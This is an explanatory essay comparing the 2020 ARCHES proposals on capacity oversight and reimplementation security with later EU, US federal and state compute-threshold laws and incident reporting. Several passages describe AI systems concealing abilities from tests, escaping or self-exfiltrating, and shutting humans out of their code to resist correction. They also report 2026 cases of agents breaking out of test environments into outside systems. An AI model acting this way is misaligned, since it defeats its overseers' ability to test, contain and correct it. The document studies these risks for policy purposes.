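# Two ARCHES proposals of 2020, oversight criteria and reimplementation security, compared with later compute thresholds and model-weight security

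## The two 2020 proposals and how to score them

In June 2020, Andrew Critch of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley and David Krueger of MILA, an AI institute at the Université de Montréal, published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). The report lists 29 directions for technical research that might lower the chance of artificial intelligence causing human extinction. Two of them concern problems that legislators and security engineers began to work on seriously a few years later. Direction 26, "capacity oversight criteria", is about identifying the resources or abilities that should bring an AI developer under outside oversight. Direction 28, "reimplementation security", is about stopping people from altering or rebuilding AI systems in ways that make them unsafe.

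Critch and Krueger wrote ARCHES for AI researchers. They did not try to show that extinction is likely, and they did not rank the research directions. For each direction, they included a passage on the harm the research itself could do, and they warn that these passages describe what might happen and are not forecasts.

### Prepotent AI and the many-to-many problem

On the web page for Critch and Krueger's *ARCHES*, Critch says the work aims to show how many kinds of AI research bear on human survival and to introduce the concept of prepotence. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and no group of people then alive could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to.

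A prepotent system need not be a "superintelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect far smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger name three abilities that might each be enough: doing science and engineering better than all the world's experts together, copying itself and consuming resources faster than people can react, or manipulating whole nations into giving up control. They point out that a virus can kill a large animal without being cleverer than it, just by getting past its immune system. They call a prepotent system misaligned if humans could not survive its deployment, and they expect such systems to be misaligned by default, because people need a narrow range of air, water, temperature and food that machines can do without.

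The definition of prepotence makes oversight difficult. Nobody can learn about prepotence from the first accident, because nobody could undo it. Testing beforehand may also mislead. Critch and Krueger describe systems that conceal their abilities, either because developers unwittingly selected the ones that looked harmless or because the systems learned to work around the tests. A system's hardware is probably harder to conceal than its abilities. In Direction 5, on reasoners with limited computing power, they suggest that bounds on ability could show whether a system has enough computation to be prepotent, and they say this work would benefit Direction 26.

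Both directions belong to the last group in ARCHES, where many people delegate tasks to many AI systems ("multi/multi delegation"). Critch and Krueger expected the world to reach this situation quickly. Once one developer can get good work out of one powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control, the developer will want to sell copies, and rivals will want to reproduce the result, so one careful developer is no longer enough. Within each group, they distinguish the human abilities to comprehend, instruct and control AI systems. They put Direction 28 under control. They put Direction 26 under comprehension because an audit lets outsiders find out what a private developer is doing.

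### Training compute, weights and fine-tuning

Much of what came later depends on the terms "weights", "FLOP" and "training compute", which appear in neither proposal. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, engineers run examples through the calculation, measure the error and adjust the weights to reduce it, repeating this until the model is good enough. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and training compute is the total number of these operations in the whole training run.

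For language models a common rule of thumb puts the total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and a trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand chips that each manage 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take roughly 70 days over it. Training compute thus stands in for hardware, time and money, which is why a regulator might want to count it.

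The finished weights are a file. At two bytes per weight, the model in this example takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable machines without the original training data or chips, and can also train it further. This further training is called fine-tuning and usually uses a small set of examples. By the same formula, fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the first run, and may be enough to teach it a new skill or stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

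So the first training run is expensive and easy to notice, while copying and altering the trained model is cheap. Direction 26 mostly concerns the training run, and Direction 28 mostly concerns the copying and altering.

### Direction 26: who should come under oversight

Critch and Krueger ask for "quantitative and qualitative criteria" that describe which capacities are necessary, or sufficient, for a research group to develop a prepotent AI system. Authorities could use these criteria to decide which groups must register and submit to audits. The criteria would assess a group and its resources, so they differ from a rule that assesses one finished model at a time, even if both use the same numerical threshold.

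Rules based on "necessary" and "sufficient" capacity would be very different. Suppose, to simplify, that capacity were a single quantity. No group below some level could build a prepotent system, while any competent group above some higher level could. A rule triggered at the lower level would cover every dangerous group but also many harmless ones. Setting the trigger at the higher level would exclude groups that are harmless because they lack capacity, but it would also miss groups that could build such a system with less. Between the two levels, a group's success would depend on its skill and algorithms, and better algorithms would lower both levels over time. Critch and Krueger want research on both conditions and do not choose between them.

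Critch and Krueger do offer a political argument. Even people who worry that regulation will hurt innovation might accept that a group able to build and deploy something unstoppable should not work unobserved. People disagree about how far regulation should go, and countries will settle that differently, but Critch and Krueger hope for worldwide limits on this narrow point. Their precedents from biology are the US National Institutes of Health guidelines for research with recombinant nucleic acids and a US advisory board's recommendations on gain-of-function experiments, which give organisms new properties.

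Critch and Krueger's main analogy is to US farms, which take on legal duties as they pass certain sizes. They propose the same principle for large amounts of data, communication bandwidth or processing power. They cite a list of farm rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Laws and Regulations that Apply to Your Agricultural Operation by Farm Activity*, which is still online in an updated version. Under these rules, a farm with its own well will most likely have to test the water for coliform bacteria and nitrate if it serves 25 people or has 15 service connections for at least 60 days a year. A farm that stores more than 2,500 US gallons of oil above ground, where a spill could reasonably be expected to reach a river or a shoreline, must draw up a prevention plan, which the farmer can sometimes certify without an engineer. If it stores at least a million gallons and certain harm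 factors are present, it must also submit a response plan to the agency. Construction that disturbs an acre or more needs a stormwater permit.

The farm rules improve on a single quantity threshold. Several also take circumstances into account, so oil far from any water does not trigger the prevention plan. The duties grow with the quantity, from a plan that the farmer may certify alone to one that the agency receives. For the most dangerous materials, EPA lists a general duty to identify hazards and run a safe facility, which applies to "any quantity". The analogy is weak in one respect, because regulators know fairly well what a gallon of diesel does to a stream, but nobody in 2020 could say what effect a given amount of processing power would have in the hands of a given group.

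Critch and Krueger think society will at some point have to draw agreed lines between four kinds of computing activity:

- activity that everyone should consider obviously safe;
- activity that calls for precautions which developers apply to themselves;
- activity that calls for oversight by a third-party regulator;
- activity that nobody may undertake under any conditions, such as building a misaligned prepotent system.

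ARCHES does not say where to draw the lines for oversight, but calls for research to decide. Here it widens its scope from prepotent systems to any that could cause a catastrophic destabilisation of society short of extinction.

Building many prepotent systems to see what they needed is out of the question, so Critch and Krueger propose to start with games. Researchers would measure how processing speed, memory and parallel hardware affect the ability to beat humans or other programs. They would do this for several families of algorithms, since the relationship may differ between them. Researchers could also study generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks in which one produces, for example, fake images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Engineers already limit the computation of one network so that it does not get too far ahead of the other too early.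 Such cases might show when a faster learner gains a permanent advantage.

The next step would be a theory that predicts which of two systems will dominate without having them compete. Applied to two human populations, it could support a treaty that forbids either side from becoming "relatively prepotent" towards the other. It could also be used to compare machines with computational models of human thinking, which might yield the resource level at which a system learns too fast for human society to adapt. The programme is ambitious because civilisation differs greatly from video games. Strength in a game with fixed rules may be a poor predictor of success in a contest where one side can change the rules, buy more hardware or lie.

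Critch and Krueger themselves raise three dangers. First, experiments on relative dominance could produce systems with a general tendency to dominate. Second, published findings about what it takes to build a prepotent system could encourage malicious actors to build one, so researchers should be discreet about sharing them. Third, whoever sets the criteria should expect many developers to settle just below any published limit, as drivers do with speed limits. The second and third dangers conflict, and Critch and Krueger don't resolve the conflict. A legal duty to register is hardly workable if developers may not know when it applies, but the more precisely the law defines its trigger, the more information it gives to evasive developers and malicious actors.

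### Direction 28: stopping unsafe alterations

The second proposal assumes that many parties already use many AI systems. Critch and Krueger want to prevent any one party from modifying or "otherwise reimplementing" a system when doing so would endanger the safety or ethics of the whole arrangement. They compare the system to an employee who can make large payments from the company's account. One hopes that an outsider could not get the money by slipping him a drug that clouds his judgement.

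ARCHES lists three measures. First, if people could modify or scale up an AI system into something that threatens public safety, its developers should probably obfuscate the code before sharing it with the public, with more effort for greater risks. (Obfuscated code still runs, but a reader cannot easily work out how.) Second, a developer with a large staff may need procedures that let employees experiment on a near-prepotent system, and change it, without read access to the full source code. Third, access to hardware powerful enough to reverse-engineer the software of such systems should be closely monitored and, in many cases, restricted. ARCHES refers back to Direction 26 here, so it treats hardware both as something that can trigger oversight of a group and as something to keep from people who might misuse it.

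Critch and Krueger suggest technical work for each measure. They think a good start would be to find obfuscation methods that suit machine learning and do not slow it down much. They suggest protecting hardware in cloud data centres with machine-learning methods that detect intruders. Supply-chain monitoring, which companies already use to forecast demand, might reveal large collections of computers outside the cloud.

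Throughout Direction 28, the thing to protect is "code", which is a slightly odd target for a neural network. The program that runs one can be short, and most of what makes a model capable is in the weights. Weights are already obscure, since people learn next to nothing from reading billions of numbers, but that has never prevented fine-tuning, which doesn't require understanding them. Obfuscation would have to stop people from training the system, which is harder than stopping them from reading it. The aim of Direction 28 and the idea of limiting what employees can see still apply to weights, but the first measure, obfuscation, applies less well.

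ARCHES warns that a powerful AI system that resisted correction could use the same security techniques to shut all humans out of its code, including those trying to repair it. Critch and Krueger also imagine AI-based malware that would make it extremely hard to restore an infected machine to a clean state.

### Theft, which is mostly elsewhere

Direction 28 is mainly about people who alter or rebuild a model, whereas today's debates often concern spies and hackers who steal one. The report covers theft much earlier, where Critch and Krueger classify the ways a misaligned prepotent system could come into use. One class is "involuntary" deployment, against the direct intentions of the team that made the system. The developers may release it by mistake, as in a meltdown at a power plant, where someone is responsible but no one intended it. Hackers may get hold of the code base and deploy it,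 perhaps without knowing what it is. A military or terrorist group may take it by force. Or a running copy may acquire its own deployment as a goal and find a way out without permission.

The two passages are linked in one place, Direction 5, where Critch and Krueger write that upper bounds on the abilities of malicious hackers would help Direction 28 by making it possible to estimate whether hackers have the resources to retrain, reprogram or otherwise compromise a powerful system. They add that such bounds would not protect against designers' mistaken assumptions, which they call the main source of real security breaches. Still, a company that guards its weights against theft today addresses the concern in the passage on involuntary deployment at least as directly as the one in Direction 28. The comparison therefore treats theft as a separate claim.

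### Eleven claims

The claims below restate proposals and warnings from ARCHES, which were not written as a list of predictions, so that they can be checked against later events. Claims 1 to 6 come from Direction 26, claims 7 to 9 and 11 from Direction 28, and claim 10 from the passage on involuntary deployment.

1. Authorities require AI developers to register or undergo audits once they command a certain amount of data, bandwidth or processing power.
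2. Rules divide AI work into four bands: obviously safe, subject to the developer's own precautions, subject to third-party oversight, and forbidden.
3. Countries that regulate AI differently nevertheless agree on a capacity beyond which no group may work without outside oversight.
4. Researchers establish, by experiment and theory, which resources are necessary or sufficient for an AI system to dominate its competitors, humans included.
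5. Published criteria lead malicious actors to seek the capacities that the criteria describe.
6. Developers gather just below published limits.
7. People can turn publicly available systems into dangerous ones, and developers obfuscate such systems before they share them.
8. Developers of the most powerful systems let staff run experiments and make changes without read access to the whole.
9. Authorities or suppliers monitor, and in many cases restrict, access to hardware that could serve to reverse-engineer powerful systems.
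10. Powerful systems get out against their developers' wishes, through accident, theft, force or the system's own actions.
11. An AI system uses protective techniques of this kind to prevent humans from correcting it.

### Rules for the grades

A claim is *matched* if a law in force, a documented practice or a well-attested event contains all its elements. It is *partly matched* if the central mechanism is present but another element is missing or different. For claim 1, this grade would cover a trigger that applies to single models rather than the groups Critch and Krueger had in mind, a purely voluntary scheme, or a statute that has not yet taken effect. Claim 7 has a premise and a remedy, so it is partly matched if people do make released systems dangerous but nobody obfuscates those systems. A claim is *not matched* if nothing of the kind has happened, if the opposite has happened, or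 if there is no public evidence either way. Lack of evidence will matter for claims 5 and 8, since malicious actors and security departments both keep their activities quiet.

As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a prepotent system, so most of the claims would fail on a strict reading. Critch and Krueger themselves note that many people would want oversight to begin far below prepotence, so a rule or incident that concerns lesser but still catastrophic dangers can count. For claims 7, 8 and 10, protection or theft of weights counts as well as protection or theft of code. The content of claim 4 is read strictly because the claim is about knowing what resources make possible, and a number in a statute doesn't prove that anyone knows this. For the warnings in claims 5, 6, 10 and 11, "not matched" means only that the danger has not appeared, and it doesn't count against Critch and Krueger,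 who said they were not forecasting.

The grades record only fit. Whether what Critch and Krueger proposed has appeared is a separate question from whether anyone did the research they proposed, and the answers can easily differ. A parliament can choose a compute threshold because it seems to cover the right few companies, without any experiments on competitive dominance, in which case claim 1 may succeed while claim 4 fails. Similarly, under Direction 28, a developer might secure its weights without doing any of the obfuscation research.

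A third question is whether ARCHES caused any of it. Answering that requires separate evidence, in the form of a citation, an acknowledgement, a drafting record, or testimony from someone who took part. ARCHES can't have caused anything already in place before June 2020. For the rest, similarity and good timing are weak evidence, because anyone who had read the farm rules or the biosafety guidelines could have found the idea of duties that begin at a certain size there, as Critch and Krueger did.

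## The EU AI Act's compute threshold

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a compute threshold that is the closest match in European law to the trigger Critch and Krueger wanted. A developer who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, which presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and supervises the developer accordingly. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by level of risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the member governments added one later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the chapter has applied since 2 August 2025.

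### Two lines, at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP

The chapter covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers can't easily tell whether a model fits that description, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will follow them when enforcing the Act unless the EU's Court of Justice corrects its interpretation.

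The threshold of 10²³ FLOP is typical of the compute used to train a model with about a billion parameters (roughly, weights) on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models of about this size at between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, had the lowest estimate and fell below the threshold, because its developers had trained it on comparatively little text. However, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech or play chess is outside the chapter, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is covered.

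The second line picks out the models with systemic risk. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model also belongs if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the developer proves otherwise.

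"Cumulative" compute includes more than the main training run. Developers must also count fine-tuning and the computation they use to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discard. They may leave out safety testing and exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. They may also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where engineers train one model on the outputs of another.

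### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can begin before the model exists. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it begins when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". Because developers allocate computing power well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start the main run and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute use in case the plan changes.

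With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The developer bears the burden of proof. It should supply actual or forecast benchmark results and is strongly advised to add details such as the model's architecture and training data. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless. In the European Commission's view, safeguards reduce a systemic risk that still exists, so they help the developer meet its duties but don't change the classification. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the developer must notify again when the facts change substantially.

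The Commission can also designate a model without a notification, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first criteria listed in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation lets the Commission cover highly capable models trained with too little compute to trigger the presumption.

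All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with partial exemptions for open-source models that don't pose systemic risk. For systemic-risk models, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The risk assessment must continue throughout the model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail, including on security measures.

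The duty to report incidents is relevant to claim 10, which is about systems that get out against their developers' wishes. The Commission interprets "serious incident" to include theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", where the model itself copies them out. Critch and Krueger listed both as escape routes in 2020.

### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The Commission's guidelines contain the same rule of thumb as the one given earlier, for language models of this general type:

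C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is nearly four times the threshold. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% in such estimates, but even a figure 30% lower would be about 2.7 × 10²⁵, so Llama 3.1 405B falls under the presumption. Meta has until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, because the model was on the market before 2 August 2025. By then the model will be three years old, and Meta could reasonably argue that it no longer matches the most advanced ones. The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" to move as models improve.

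A developer may also calculate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and assumes that the developer achieves half of that. At this rate, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours. A company with 10,000 such chips would reach the threshold in a little over three weeks.

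### Who answers for a modified model

Direction 28 was about people who alter a system that someone else built. The Act has to deal with them too, since a company may take an existing model, train it further and sell the result. The Act does not settle when such a company becomes the legal provider of the new version. In the guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as an indicator, and the modification must take more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

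For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, equivalent to further training on about 5.2 trillion tokens. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the trigger is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model. Anyone whose modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the trigger must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties for the modified version.

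The Commission acknowledges that few modifications come close to this amount of compute, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the trigger. Even a run that small may make the model unsafe. The general test, a significant change in systemic risk, could in principle cover it, but the numerical indicator does not.

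The Commission justifies the high threshold by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risks, so the modifier should be responsible for them. This implies that developers should foresee the effects of smaller modifications in their own risk assessments. That is a heavy responsibility for the developer of an open-weight model, who can't control who fine-tunes it or for what purpose.

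### The threshold and the list in 2026

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do this by a delegated act, which changes details of a law without the full legislative process. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note seen by the news service MLex listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority.

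Pressure to change the threshold came from the number of models about to cross it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably do so within months. He described the threshold as a product of 2023 and wrote that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, without getting a commitment. A presumption meant to identify the most advanced models works badly if it covers dozens of ordinary ones. Still, the figure in the official text was 10²⁵ in late November 2026, and there was no sign of a delegated act to change it.

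It is also not publicly known which models are classified as having systemic risk. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. By late November the Commission had not published a list, and no designation under Annex XIII had been confirmed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone who ignored the chapter. It gained that power on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had just postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but as the National Law Review noted, it left the general-purpose rules on schedule.

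The Commission can now act through its AI Office to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press story carried by KIRO 7, reported that the office was taking on 38 more people and that the Commission reserved the right to interview company staff during investigations. The Commission had also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

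The Commission first used these powers in late August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said leading developers, which she did not name, had to supply information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of legally binding requests. One covered security against physical, human and AI-related threats, independent external evaluation, and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

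The Commission does not want to depend on developers' own accounts. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this.

During the summer, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that on 6 November the AI Office had sent both companies further questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the office asked how many incidents there had been, which kinds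 had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. The companies had replied to its August requests, and officials were still analysing the replies.

Her account also showed that the reporting duty can't help with incidents the developer hasn't noticed. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing.

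It is also unclear how far the Act covers these cases, and Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. But the Commission's guidelines start a model's life at the main training run and expect developers to manage its risks from then on. If the courts read the Act narrowly, it would be weakest before release, when a developer knows least about what its model can do.

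Constantin's article refers to an investigation, but Virkkunen was more cautious in November. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations may follow.

### How far the Act fits Direction 26

Much of claim 1, on registration or audits triggered by a developer's resources, is now law. Training compute depends on both processing power and data, notification is a form of registration, and the AI Office can examine a developer's models and documents. The claim is only *partly matched* because the Act ties its duties to models rather than research groups.

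A company with 10,000 H100 chips could cross the threshold in any given month, but it doesn't have to notify the Commission if it trains a series of models that each stay below 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The compute it spends on exploratory research doesn't count either, although such research is how a group gets better at building powerful systems. The duties also apply only if the developer puts the model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this broadly, including internal use that is essential to a product or affects people's rights in the Union. A group that kept a model entirely to itself might still escape these duties, even though a prepotent system can be dangerous without being sold.

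Systemic risk is also a much lower bar than prepotence. It covers any significant effect on the EU market that stems from the reach of the most advanced models or from their harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Commission's list of such risks, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, includes chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control comes closest to what Critch and Krueger feared, but the Act applies even if the damage is reversible, so incident reports make sense. For a prepotent system, the first report would come too late, and a duty to notify early would be more useful.

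The two approaches would move the threshold in opposite directions over time. "High-impact" in the Act means comparable with the best models of the day, so the threshold has to rise as developers use more compute if it is to keep identifying the leading models. Prepotence depends on what humanity can withstand, which does not rise with each new generation of models, so a threshold for prepotence would have to fall as algorithms improve.

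The Act's compute threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient even for systemic risk, since the Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer can rebut the presumption above it. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities and prefers it mainly because developers can estimate it easily. That makes it a sensible basis for a register, but it adds nothing to the research in claim 4. The Act also gives little support to claim 3, which was about agreement between countries. It applies to foreign developers who supply the EU market, but only as a condition of access to that market.

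The Act clearly draws the third of the four lines in claim 2, between a developer's own precautions and outside oversight, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The line around obviously safe activity has only a rough counterpart at 10²³, since models below that figure fall outside the chapter without anyone having judged them safe. Between the two figures, developers must provide documentation and take copyright measures, which are not really precautions against catastrophe. The Act also bans some practices outright, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images as examples. But these bans concern what people do with AI, and no amount of compute or capability makes a model illegal to build. Claim 2 is therefore *partly matched*. The Act comes closest to the fourth line in the Commission's power to order a dangerous model off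 the market, which applies case by case to models that developers have already built.

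## US executive orders and the state laws that followed

President Joe Biden imposed federal reporting duties on large AI developers through Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, before the EU did. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but state law still uses its main threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP.

### What developers had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) had three triggers, which were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

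- A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, counted above 10²³ operations.
- A computing cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. Its machines had to stand in a single data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The general threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two. The biological threshold is one-thousandth of the general one. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach it in about three days at 40% of their capacity, so it could have applied to fairly small laboratories.

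A company that was developing such a model, or showed that it intended to, had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the weights and what physical and digital measures protected them. It also had to report the results of "red-teaming", in which testers act as adversaries to find flaws. Until the government issued guidance on such tests, the results had to include any tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and a model's ability to replicate itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

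The order thus combined the concerns of both ARCHES proposals. Computing power determined who had to report, as in Direction 26, and companies had to describe how they protected the model's weights, though the order set no minimum standard for this protection. The definition of the models concerned, "dual-use foundation models", also reflects the worry behind Direction 28. It included models that "could be easily modified" to become dangerous, even if the developer had added safeguards. One of its examples of danger was a model that evades human control through deception.

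### The cluster calculation

The cluster trigger is the closest of the three to what Critch and Krueger had in mind, because it depends on what a group owns and would apply even if the group had never trained a model. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the number needed is

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips.

With Nvidia's H100 it is about 101,000. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, the time such a cluster needs to reach the model threshold is

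10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Anyone with a reportable cluster could therefore train a reportable model in a month. A company with 10,000 of the same chips would not have to report its cluster, but the model trigger would apply when its training reached 10²⁶ operations, after about 290 days. The cluster trigger would also cover a group that could train such a model quickly but hasn't started.

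The threshold applied to each data centre separately, which left a gap. A company with 60,000 chips in each of two centres would have had more than enough computing power in total, but neither site would have reached the threshold.

### The Commerce Department's rule

Commerce acted under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September the bureau proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register, under the title *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

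Under the proposal, anyone in the United States would notify the Bureau each quarter if they planned, within the next six months, a training run above 10²⁶ operations or a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second. The Bureau would send questions about training, weights and red-teaming, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. A developer with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop. That would have kept developers reporting for nearly two years after their last large project, which suits a rule about capacity better than a rule about products.

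The Bureau also dropped the single-site condition and raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It planned to cover biological models in a separate survey. It would keep the answers confidential. It wanted them partly so the government would know whether defence suppliers could get AI models and rely on them.

At the time, the Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the 10²⁶ threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". Preparing for models that hardly existed yet was sensible if the first of them might be dangerous.

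The rule never took effect. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposal that the department had not finalised. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Trump then rescinded the underlying order, Executive Order 14110, through Executive Order 14148. Executive Order 14110 had been in force for less than 15 months.

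### California's two attempts

California's legislature tried to write the 10²⁶ figure into state law while the federal order was still in force. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill would also have covered modified versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is close to the one-third rule that the European Commission later adopted for modified models.

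Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down completely, and a yearly outside audit. They would also have had to take reasonable precautions against theft and against unsafe changes after training, a requirement very close to Direction 28. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous.

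SB 53, a milder law in force since January 2026, kept SB 1047's compute threshold but replaced its cost test with a revenue test. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer", and one whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" with additional duties. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, SB 53 requires developers to maintain and publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It does not include SB 1047's outside audit or shutdown requirement.

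### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The first version, described in Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered some distilled models if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation. The amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's thresholds. The final definition, as given in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, depends on a model's own training compute, so a distilled copy below 10²⁶ operations apparently no longer counts.

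The rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes two levels of duty. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents. Fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold. The definition of a frontier developer also includes anyone who has started a training run and intends to use that much compute, so the law can apply to a developer before the model is finished.

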